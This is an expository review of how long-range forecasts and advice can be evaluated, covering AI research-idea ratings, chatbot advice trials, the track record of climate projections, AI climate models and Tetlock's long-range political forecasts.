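Training a chatbot to forecast on simulated outcomes teaches it to match the world model's probabilities, because that gets the best expected Brier score in training even if the true probabilities are different. If the world model gives a flood a 10% chance and the true chance is 40%, the chatbot will learn to say 10%. Its expected score in the real world is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. Running more simulations would only make it more certain to learn the wrong number.

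Hindsight simulation could still be useful for climate advice, because an evaluator who has watched a simulated city flood is less likely to be impressed by a confident tone. But to train an accurate forecaster, developers would also need evidence from outside the world model's simulations that it is right about ice and emissions. In the shopping task, anyone could check a simulated purchase against the product table. For 2100, the best substitutes for that table are climate models, whose results are also projections. The chatbot and the world model may also have learned from the same scientific reports, in which case they would probably share any mistakes in them, even if the world model's prompt left out the conversation.

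Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture complicated long-term chains of cause and effect. A model built by hand at least makes its assumptions easier to inspect. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes how the economist Taha Choukhmane and his co-authors used such a model to evaluate advice whose results would take most of a lifetime to appear. They modelled how incomes, jobs, investments and taxes typically develop, collected requests for advice from 1,000 adults, and simulated people from age 22 to 89 following the answers that recent language models gave.

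The simulated people asked for advice repeatedly as their circumstances changed. Nearly all of those over 30 built up sizable savings, but the models told people who had lost a job to cut their spending too sharply, even when they had savings to draw on. Small differences also accumulated. Prompts from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to almost $100,000, or 6%, less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people who had.

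Like climate projections, these results depend on assumptions. For example, the researchers' more detailed prompts told the language models to assume that US tax law and Social Security rules would stay the same. Economists have an advantage over climate scientists because they can compare their model with the records of many people who have already worked and retired. Climate scientists have only one planet to observe, and the century they are simulating is not over.

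### Research ideas before and after the work

Researchers usually have to build a proposed method to find out whether it works. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that experts had already rated. Of these ideas, 24 came from a system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. All of them were about ways of prompting language models.

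The researchers chose their topics and were randomly assigned ideas within them. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They had three months, worked an average of 103 hours and each wrote a short paper. 58 expert reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table shows average scores out of 10.

| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
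|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas were rated higher at first and ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 ideas the final differences were not statistically significant. The early ratings therefore overstated how good the AI ideas were relative to the human ones, though the experiment does not show that the human ideas were better.

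Before the work began, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed and rated it on that basis. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed weak comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. A more careful reviewer might have caught some problems at the start, such as one AI idea's need for data that did not exist. Several other ideas proposed large studies with human raters, which had impressed the early reviewers. The researchers replaced these studies with cheaper automatic scoring in six projects, but excluding those six did not change the result.

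The average effectiveness score of the human ideas hardly changed, but the correlation between an idea's early and late effectiveness scores was only 0.02. Reviewers were right about the human ideas as a group but had almost no success in telling which ones would do well. For overall scores, the correlation was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate relationship. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.48 to 0.32, and disagreement between reviewers would pull any measured correlation toward zero.

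An idea can also get a bad result because it was carried out badly. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that carrying out an idea is costly and that the result depends on both the quality of the idea and the skill of the person doing the work. Si and colleagues dealt with differences in skill by assigning ideas at random. This makes the comparison between groups fair but leaves the score of any single idea uncertain. They paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and at those rates 43 outcomes cost roughly $114,000 in pay alone. A comparison that needed 1,760 outcomes would cost more than $4.5 million.

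Carrying out a research idea is slow, so some researchers skip that step and others automate it. *LitPivot* (2026), which tested a tool for developing research ideas, had experts rate only how well each idea was grounded in existing literature, because judging feasibility or impact would require long-term work. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had people rate written ideas, then used software to attempt the research and a language model to judge the resulting notes. Automation makes results easier to get, but an idea can be judged poorly because the software failed.

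The late scores in the study by Si and colleagues are also opinions, though better informed than the early ones. Reviewers had the experimental results but did not know whether anyone would find the methods useful five years later.

### Ratings after days or weeks

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people's everyday use of chatbots. A browser extension prompted them to rate a chatbot's answer, then to rate it again when a related email appeared. Over two weeks, the researchers collected 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the two ratings in a pair. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those.

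One participant trusted a chatbot's description of a workplace policy and confidently repeated it to colleagues, one of whom explained that the policy had been repealed. Participants generally said they changed their minds because they had checked or used an answer, not just because time had passed. But the change was statistically significant for only one of five qualities, trust (p = 0.045), and one such result in five can easily occur by chance. About 69% of the captured conversations were about homework, and a related email did not prove that anyone had acted on the advice.

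Unlike these studies of ratings, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) compared people who received an AI system's advice with people who did not. In this randomised trial of 2,302 people in the UK, most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

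Even in the hobby group, about 60% reported following advice from the chatbot. Without the control group, developers could have mistaken this for evidence that the advice worked. Three weeks may be too soon for a career change to bring benefits, so the trial cannot rule out later ones.

Asking raters to think further ahead is much cheaper than running a trial, but it may add little information. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), people ranked advice from several sources twice, first by immediate preference and then by how much they expected it to help in the longer term. Across two studies, a source's results on the two questions never differed by more than four percentage points. The preferred advice may have been more helpful in the long term, but the experiment measured only what raters expected, because they answered both questions before seeing how the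 advice turned out.

### From months to decades

Ratings fell when a result exposed something that evaluators had missed, and a longer wait did not always mean a larger drop. Ratings of one shopping chatbot fell sharply within five minutes, while the effectiveness scores of human research ideas barely changed over three months, so no one can extrapolate from these experiments to a thirty-year delay.

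These experiments show that high early ratings can accompany bad results, and that training on such ratings can make the results worse. Both problems could be larger over decades, because there is more for evaluators to miss. However, some things are easier to predict over a long period than a short one. For example, natural variations can hide the effect of greenhouse gases on global temperature over two years, but the effect is clearer over fifty. A rating method that fails over three months could still work for some questions about 2080, but developers would need separate evidence that it does.

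Liang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much an evaluator can miss by looking only a limited distance ahead. Suppose each year counts for γ times as much as the year before. Outcomes after year N can then change the comparison between two pieces of advice by up to γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. If γ is 0.98, five years of results leave up to 89% of that difference unseen, and 75 years leave up to 22%. The unseen part can be much smaller, as with a television whose only important feature is its resolution, where it is close to zero as soon as the buyer turns the television on. But if a pension reform raises contributions now and pays out in thirty years, the first five years would show mostly the costs.

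## Climate projections and AI climate models against the record

Climate scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970, so evaluators can check the oldest ones against decades of observations instead of simulating the outcome or asking raters to imagine it. These early projections did well, but that doesn't guarantee that newer models, or projections of other parts of the climate, will do the same.

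### Seventeen projections that came due

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed. Fourteen came from 11 scientific papers and three from the first three IPCC assessments. The researchers included a paper only if it gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide (CO2) concentrations used to project them, which let them separate mistakes about the climate from mistakes about emissions.

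They scored each projection from its publication until 2017 or the projection's end, whichever came first. They calculated the difference between the projected and observed rates of warming, with a 95% confidence interval. If the interval included zero, they called the projection consistent with observations. Ten of the 17 were consistent, while four had projected too much warming and three too little.

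One projection that was too warm came from James Hansen and colleagues at NASA in 1988 and featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress that year. Scenario B, which Hansen's team described as perhaps the most plausible of its three scenarios, overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%.

Much of this error came from the scenario rather than the physics. In eight of the 17 projections, forcing rose significantly faster or slower than it did in reality. In Scenario B, it rose 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, largely because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases) than there turned out to be.

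To judge the physics separately, Hausfather and colleagues calculated an implied transient climate response. The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming at the time CO2 has doubled, if its concentration rises by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. The formula is:

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of CO2, which the researchers set at 3.7 watts per square metre. The ratio ΔT/ΔF is the warming per unit of forcing, and multiplying it by F₂ₓ gives the warming expected from doubled CO2.

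Suppose a projection shows 0.75°C of warming while forcing rises by 1.5 watts per square metre. Its implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.75 / 1.5, or 1.85°C. If people emit less than expected, forcing might rise by only 1 watt and the temperature by 0.5°C. The projection would overestimate the warming by half because it assumed too many emissions. But the implied TCR of the real world would be 3.7 × 0.5 / 1, also 1.85°C, so the model would have correctly estimated how much warming a given forcing produces.

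By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, including Hansen's Scenario B. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 means perfect agreement and a score below 0 means that predicting no change would have been more accurate. The table shows some of the scores.

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on implied TCR |
|---|---|---|
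| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1981, Scenario 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Scenario C scores low because the formula works only if warming keeps pace with forcing. Hansen's 1988 scenarios all used the same model, so they should have given similar ratios of warming to forcing. But forcing in Scenario C hardly changes after 2000. Oceans take decades to warm, so the scenario's temperature kept rising after forcing levelled off, and its ratio came out too high.

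The increase from 10 to 14 also looks like a bigger improvement than it was, because the average skill score was 0.69 on both measures. Scientists don't know the actual forcing exactly, and that uncertainty widens the confidence intervals, making them more likely to include zero.

Beating a forecast of no change isn't hard when the planet is warming steadily, though it was more impressive for forecasts made in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. The 17 results are also far from independent, because they all depend on the temperature of one planet and five come from two papers by Hansen's team.

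### Too soon to score, too late to use

Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of data was too little to support many useful conclusions. The projection's skill score on temperature was 0.56, with an uncertainty range of 0.35 to 0.92. Even the 2001 projection, with 16 years of data, had a range of 0.15 to 0.98, so it could have been nearly perfect or only slightly better than predicting no change.

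The main problem is natural variability. During an El Niño, warm water spreads across the tropical Pacific and can raise the global average temperature by 0.1°C or more within a year. La Niña, the cool phase, has the opposite effect. These swings are large compared with a decade of warming, which has averaged 0.23°C since 1984, according to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*.

A projection's score can keep changing long after its first decade. RealClimate updated its comparison in January 2026 with temperatures for 2025. Hansen's Scenario B projected warming of 0.29°C per decade since 1984, about 26% faster than the observed rate. The earlier figure of 54% covers a different period and uses several temperature records, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, the exceptional warmth of 2023 and 2024 has probably improved Scenario B's score.

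Scientists had stopped using nearly all of these models by the time anyone could score their projections properly. Many early models calculated a single average temperature from the energy entering and leaving the planet, while modern models simulate winds, oceans and ice in three dimensions. Hausfather and colleagues argue that the old results still matter because they suggest that climate models capture what drives global temperature over several decades. This seems right for the global average, which depends on the planet's energy balance in old and new models alike. It is less convincing for regional rainfall, which the simplest early models did not simulate.

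The track record of climate models is weaker evidence for a language model's prediction of the sea level in 2100. The prediction may follow published projections or draw on something else in the training data. An evaluator would have to establish how the language model reached its answer before treating the success of climate models as evidence for it.

### Accurate totals with inaccurate parts

Mitchell's 1970 projection has one of the best scores for temperature and one of the worst for implied TCR. His model, like several others from the 1970s, assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly to a change in forcing. But the oceans absorb much of the heat and delay the warming, so these models warmed too much for a given forcing. Their forcing was also too low, because CO2 was the only human influence they included, and the two errors roughly cancelled out in the temperature projections.

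Training on outcomes alone would have rewarded Mitchell's model for its accurate temperatures, even though they relied on errors that offset each other. Such errors are unlikely to cancel indefinitely, because they have unrelated causes. The oceans' delay of warming depends on how fast they take up heat, while the missing forcing depends on how much methane and other pollution people emit. A physicist reviewing the model in 1970 could have noticed that it left out the oceans' delay, decades before anyone could have detected the problem from temperature records.

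*Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (Plaisance, 2025), a Tulane University press release, describes how Torbjörn Törnqvist and a colleague compared projections from the mid-1990s with about thirty years of satellite measurements. The IPCC's 1996 assessment gave 8 cm as the most likely rise over this period, and satellites measured about 9 cm, according to heise online's *Climate change*. But the projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, the projection must have overestimated the other contributions by roughly 1 cm.

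An error of 2 cm matters little to a coastal city today, but the projection was weakest on ice sheets, which could matter most by 2100. A model could predict the expansion of warming water almost perfectly, match total sea-level rise for thirty years, and still greatly underestimate the rise by the end of the century.

In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo tested newer regional projections, which start in 2007, against satellite data up to 2022. After filtering out natural variability, Camargo found agreement within the 90% confidence interval across 96% of the ocean's area. Intervals of the right width would miss about 10% of the time, so these may have been slightly too wide, but the 96% is imprecise because sea levels in neighbouring areas rise and fall together. The projections tended to be too high for the part of the rise that comes from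 added water, such as meltwater from ice. The 1996 projection had been too low on ice sheets, so evaluators can't assume that projections of ice loss always err in the same direction.

### Hindcasts and tuning

Scientists can test a climate model with a hindcast as soon as the model is ready. They run it over a past period, give it data on the greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other influences of that time, and compare the result with records, which may cover more than a century.

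A hindcast has a weakness as a test because the model's developers already know the answer. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes that are often about 100 km wide, which is too coarse to simulate individual clouds, so developers represent clouds with simplified formulas. Some numbers in these formulas are uncertain, and developers adjust them until the model behaves realistically, a process called tuning. Hausfather and colleagues note that hindcasts are not always independent of tuning. Nobody could have tuned a model in 1970 to match the temperatures of the 1990s, which makes the old projections a stricter test.

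Uncertainty about past forcing makes the problem worse. The IPCC's range for human forcing by 2019 is 1.96 to 3.48 watts per square metre, and it is this wide mainly because scientists don't know how much sunlight air pollution reflects. To reproduce 1.1°C of past warming, a model has to warm by 0.32°C per watt with the highest forcing and by 0.56°C per watt with the lowest. Both versions fit the past equally well, but if forcing later reaches 7 watts, the first gives 2.2°C of warming and the second gives 3.9°C. These figures ignore how the oceans delay warming.

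Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, describe a possible case of this in current models. The Earth's energy imbalance is the sunlight it absorbs minus the heat it radiates into space. Climate models agree closely on how the imbalance has changed since 2001 but disagree widely about how much of the change comes from sunlight and how much from heat. Gyuleva and colleagues suggest that the models may agree on the total because their developers tuned them to match it. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, and the separate changes in sunlight and heat are a better test because the tuning did not constrain them.

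Developers can reduce the problem by holding back some of the record, for example by tuning a model on temperatures up to 1990 and testing it on later ones. But they have usually seen the later temperatures, and if they change the model whenever it fails the test, they are tuning it to those years as well.

### Models that warm too fast

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. Its sixth phase, CMIP6, supplied the models for the IPCC's 2021 assessment. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that the average CMIP6 model warms about 25% faster than observed over the past 55 years. The main reason is a group of "hot models" in which doubling CO2 eventually causes more than 5°C of warming.

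The IPCC had usually presented the average and spread of all the models, but this time it produced its own assessed warming projections, which were closer to those of the previous generation. RealClimate handles the hot models more simply, by plotting the full set alongside a subset whose TCR falls within the IPCC's likely range of 1.4°C to 2.2°C. The subset matches observed sea surface temperatures very well, but partly because of how it was selected. Scientists had derived the range in part from past warming, using relationships between models' past and future warming called emergent constraints, so models that warmed too much in the past were more likely to fall outside it.

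Gyuleva and colleagues argue that the warming record from 1981 to 2014, which earlier studies often used to judge models, is misleading because natural variability held global temperatures down in those years. They used a statistical method to remove this effect and added satellite data on Earth's energy imbalance. They estimate a transient climate response (TCR) of 1.9–2.6°C, compared with the IPCC's very likely range of 1.2–2.4°C. A model with a TCR of 2.4°C would fail RealClimate's screening but fall well inside the new range.

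*The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026), an article for the business news site bne IntelliNews, presents the result as proof that the discarded models were right, but the study concludes only that these models are getting harder to exclude entirely. Gyuleva told Aris that the findings need confirmation from other sources. Drew Shindell, a climate scientist at Duke University, welcomed filtering out natural variability but wasn't yet convinced that radiation trends are a good way to evaluate models. The filtering also assumes that natural variability caused at least some of the difference between observed and simulated patterns of ocean warming. If the models simulate the pattern incorrectly, comparing their past warming with observations may be a poor guide to the future.

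Skeptical Science finds that older generations of climate models match the rate of warming since 1970 better than CMIP6 does, but CMIP6 is closer to the rate of the last two decades. This could mean that the planet is warming faster than the older models projected, or that natural variability has temporarily sped up the warming. It is too early to tell which, according to the post. An evaluator therefore can't yet determine which of these models to choose for a projection of 2100, even with more than fifty years of measurements.

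### How AI climate models learn

Most of a conventional climate model's behaviour comes from physical equations, and tuning adjusts the rest. AI climate models learn much more of their behaviour directly from the historical record, so it is harder to tell whether they have learned how the climate works or have only fitted the patterns in that record.

ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. It then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours, and can continue like this for centuries of simulated time. Its developers train it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional weather model. Watt-Meyer (2025), one of the developers, explains that ACE2 has built-in rules to conserve air and moisture, which help to keep small errors from building up. It can simulate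 1,500 years a day on a single chip, so a run from 2015 to 2100 would take less than an hour and a half.

NeuralGCM, from Google Research, combines a conventional program that solves the equations for large-scale air movement with a neural network that supplies the effects of processes the equations leave out, such as clouds. The developers run the two together and adjust the network until the forecasts resemble ERA5. They score the forecasts with a measure that extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities like temperature.

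This training avoids the long wait for outcomes because each prediction covers a short period and its result is already in the archive. The 36 years from 1979 to 2014 provide more than 50,000 six-hour examples of how weather develops, but they contain only one episode of global warming, and 2100 could be much warmer than any of those years. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a lower short-range error doesn't guarantee a more accurate response to forcing. It calls good performance on the historical climate necessary but insufficient.

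### A held-out decade and warmer seas

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models from six groups, including versions of ACE2 and NeuralGCM. The groups could train on ERA5 only up to 2014, which left 2015–2024 as a test period. Each model simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, using observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice.

Most of the AI models matched the average climate in ERA5 more closely than GFDL-CM4 did, a conventional model included for comparison. This comparison favours the AI models because they were trained on ERA5, while GFDL-CM4 was not tuned to it. The AI models tended to be less accurate for the test decade than for the training period, and most underestimated the test decade's temperatures.

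The researchers also supplied the sea temperatures for the test decade, and the oceans cover most of the planet. The models therefore didn't have to predict how much the oceans would warm, which is one of the main uncertainties in projections for 2100. Even so, the version of ACE2 and two other models clearly underestimated how much the air warmed.

Henn and colleagues deliberately left CO2 out of the inputs because its concentration rose steadily throughout the training period, so a model could infer the date from it and memorise when events such as major El Niños happened. But in an earlier study, a similar version of ACE2 that did receive CO2 reproduced the warming trend, and Henn and colleagues think that leaving it out probably explains the difference. The earlier version may have learned how CO2 warms the air, or merely that later years are warmer. Either would produce the same trend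 up to 2024, but the trends could be very different if emissions fell.

To test the models on a climate outside their training data, the researchers also raised all sea surface temperatures by 2°C and by 4°C. No measurements exist for such a world, so they checked for the pattern expected from physics and conventional models, in which air over the oceans warms about as much as the water and air over land warms more.

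| AI model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to warmer seas |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Close to ERA5 | Close to expected |
| DLESyM | Close to ERA5 | Close to expected |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Close to ERA5 | Warms, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 | Too little | Too little over oceans, and cooling over land |

The three models that simulated cooling over land had also underestimated the warming of the test decade, so the held-out years gave some sign of the problem. But the two ArchesWeather models did well in the test decade and still missed the extra warming over land. A developer who checked only 2015–2024 would have had little reason to prefer NeuralGCM to them. DLESyM's result for the test decade also slightly overstates its skill on unseen data, because its training data ran until mid-2016.

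NeuralGCM's physical equations may have helped it in warmer conditions, but DLESyM did well without them. Henn and colleagues suspected that some failures came from how models fill in sea temperatures over land. That handling didn't fully explain the differences, since it is similar in ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM, which behaved very differently.

Raising every sea temperature by the same amount is also unrealistic, because real oceans warm unevenly. In recent decades the eastern tropical Pacific has cooled, while most models projected warming there. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) uses the same uniform warming to study how the AIMIP models behave outside their training data, and these simulations also leave out CO2. A model could pass this kind of test and still respond wrongly to uneven warming or to CO2 itself.

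A projection for 2100 also needs an ocean that responds to the atmosphere. *A step toward AI modeling of the whole Earth system* (Sidik, 2025) describes an attempt to connect an AI atmosphere to a slab ocean, a highly simplified ocean that stores heat but has no currents. The researchers acknowledged that more realistic models would need ocean circulation and sea ice. To project sea level, developers would also have to add ice sheets.

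### Learning from simulated futures

Developers can train AI models on warmer climates by using projections from conventional models. Running a full climate model for one emissions scenario can take weeks and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so scientists build emulators, which learn to approximate its results quickly. ClimateBench, a popular test of emulators, uses simulations from the Norwegian climate model NorESM2-LM. An emulator trains on six scenarios and then predicts maps of temperature and rainfall for 2080–2100 in a seventh.

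Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, entered a much older method called linear pattern scaling, which fits two kinds of straight line:

- global temperature = a × total CO2 emissions so far + b
- local climate = c × global temperature + d

The first line is the same for the whole planet, while c and d vary by location. For example, if a region has warmed by 1.5°C for each degree of global warming, the method applies the same ratio to future warming. It can't represent sudden changes or the local effects of air pollution.

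Despite this, on three of the four kinds of map (temperature, rainfall and heavy rainfall), the linear method beat every deep learning emulator that had reported scores. Its strongest competitor overall, ClimaX, has 108 million adjustable numbers, while the linear method has fewer than 28,000. On rainfall, the linear method's error was 1.87, compared with 2.19 for ClimaX. ClimaX did better on the fourth kind of map, the difference between day and night temperatures, and on some global averages. Across all 12 scores, each of the two did better on six.

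The rainfall result was surprising because rainfall doesn't increase in a straight line with global temperature. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that natural variability was responsible. ClimateBench averages only three simulations of each scenario, so a chance run of wet decades can still affect the average. A flexible neural network may learn this chance variation as if emissions had caused it, while a straight line is too simple to fit it.

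To test this, the researchers used a German climate model with 50 simulations of each scenario. They trained both kinds of emulator on averages of different numbers of simulations and scored them against the average of all 50. The linear method predicted rainfall more accurately with three simulations, and the two were equally accurate with about six. With all 50, a neural network had a rainfall error of 0.0748 mm per day, compared with 0.0785 for the linear method. The linear method was more accurate on temperature for every number of simulations, with an error of 0.099°C compared with 0.135°C when both used all 50.

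The neural network's lead on rainfall is under 5%. The researchers stopped training it when its test error stopped improving, which may have helped it slightly. They found that some sets of three simulations favoured the neural network, so a different draw could have reversed the original ranking on rainfall. Scientists can fix this dependence on the draw by running more simulations.

ClimateBench also tests a fairly easy kind of prediction. The held-out scenario has moderate emissions, and the training data include both cooler and hotter futures, so an emulator can interpolate between them. Holding out the hottest scenario instead would make the test harder and show whether an emulator can extrapolate the way the climate model it was trained on does, but not whether that model is right about the Earth. An emulator trained on one of the CMIP6 models that warm too fast would score best by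 reproducing that error.

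## Human forecasts that took years to score

Forecasts about wars, borders and weapons programmes depend largely on human judgment, because political science has nothing like the equations in a climate model. An evaluator deciding whose forecasts for 2050 to trust might therefore prefer people whose forecasts for the past year or two were right. Developers could likewise test AI forecasters on questions that resolve within months and then rely on them for questions that take decades. This works only if short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts. Testing that assumption requires old long-range forecasts with known outcomes, and there are few good ones.

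### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In an article for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser describes his search for past forecasts that covered ten years or more. He found them hard to learn much from, partly because many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be available between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define how accurate they had to be. Another was that there would be a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

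The data needed to score a forecast may be missing even when the forecast is precise. In 1967, someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers Open Philanthropy paid to check such forecasts found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them covered only people aged 15 and over.

The examples that people cite are also unrepresentative. Muehlhauser notes that believers in long-range forecasting list a few prescient forecasts, while skeptics list a few failures. Even a complete collection can mislead if the forecasters chose easy questions, such as whether the world's population would exceed 5 billion in ten years. Correcting for this requires a baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a straight line through earlier data, but old studies rarely include one. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities,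 which evaluators need because getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who was 50% confident but a poor one for someone who was 90% confident.

Forecasters can make a vague question scorable by naming judges in advance. The forecasting website Metaculus did this for a disputed claim about a new type of nuclear reaction, naming two people to settle the question and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. A government could do the same for advice on a pension reform. But the forecasters would be predicting the judges' opinions as well as the reform's effects, and some judges might not be available thirty years later.

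### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems in a project on expert political judgment by using precise questions and numerical probabilities. Most of the forecasts covered five years or less, but some covered 10 or 25 years. After the last of these longer forecasts came due in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

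Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The researchers counted people as specialists if they had worked on the subject. For the 1997 group, specialists also had to have written about it. There were four specialists on nuclear weapons in 1988, and 11 on nuclear weapons and nine on borders in 1997. The others, whom the researchers call generalists, were also highly educated.

In both years, forecasters considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries. They estimated the chance that each would officially declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or countries would move a boundary by force or negotiation.

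India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with those of two simple rules. One rule gives every event a 0% chance. The other gives every event a probability equal to how often such events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Events that happened | Specialists | Generalists | 0% rule | Frequency rule |
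|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Both groups beat the frequency rule on borders, so these events were partly predictable.

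### Measuring accuracy with AUC

The scores get worse at longer horizons partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five. Even the frequency rule's score on nuclear weapons worsens from 0.02 to 0.10. To compare horizons more fairly, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*.

The curve plots the share of real events caught against the rate of false alarms at every probability threshold. For example, a government that acted whenever a specialist gave a country at least a 30% chance of going nuclear within five years would have caught 82% of the real cases and raised a false alarm in 4% of the others. A lower threshold would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0.5 for someone who guesses. It equals the chance that the forecaster gave a higher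 probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The 25-year nuclear values fit the study's other results. On average, specialists gave a 72% chance to events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. If the forecasts followed bell curves with these averages and the spreads the study reports, the AUCs would be about 0.98 and 0.89. This check is rough because 65% of all forecasts in the study were zero.

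AUC measures only how well a forecaster ranks events. Someone who gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 3% chance and every other country 2% would score a perfect 1, but those probabilities would have been a poor guide to how much to worry. Brier scores penalise such a forecaster, so the two measures are more useful together.

### How much rests on three countries

An AUC of 0.97 is less impressive when most of the comparisons are easy. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that it was easy to rate Pakistan a greater risk than Ireland. Their list left out countries as unlikely as Ireland but included Sweden and Brazil. Specialists gave 12 of the less likely candidates an average 25-year chance of 4%, and generalists gave them 8%. Including each of these candidates made a high AUC easier to get.

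The harder cases show a clearer difference between the groups. These are the average 25-year forecasts for the five countries with the highest figures:

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Declared nuclear power by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |

These averages and their spreads imply an average Brier score on the five countries of about 0.19 for specialists and 0.28 for generalists. The generalists would have done better by always saying 50%. So the questions as a whole were easy, but the specialists' advantage didn't come only from the easy ones. Tetlock and colleagues also found that specialists stayed ahead under several definitions of a hard case. One of these included only the three countries that went nuclear. That is a weak test, because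 anyone who gave every country a high probability would have passed it.

Three countries is a very small sample. The specialists' advantage was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the significance test treated 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as independent. Many of them concerned the same country, and Pakistan's nuclear tests followed India's within the same year. The researchers list other weaknesses, including a crude measure of expertise and a schedule that left about a minute for each country. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so they had to round a 4% chance down to zero.

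The early evidence was even weaker. The only event within five years of the forecasts was Pakistan's declaration after the 1997 round. The 82% in the example above is the share of specialists (9 of 11) who had given Pakistan at least a 30% chance. An evaluator in 2002 trying to identify the best long-range forecasters from their five-year results would have had only that one event to distinguish them. The specialists would have been the right choice, but their Brier score at that point was no better than that of the 0% rule.

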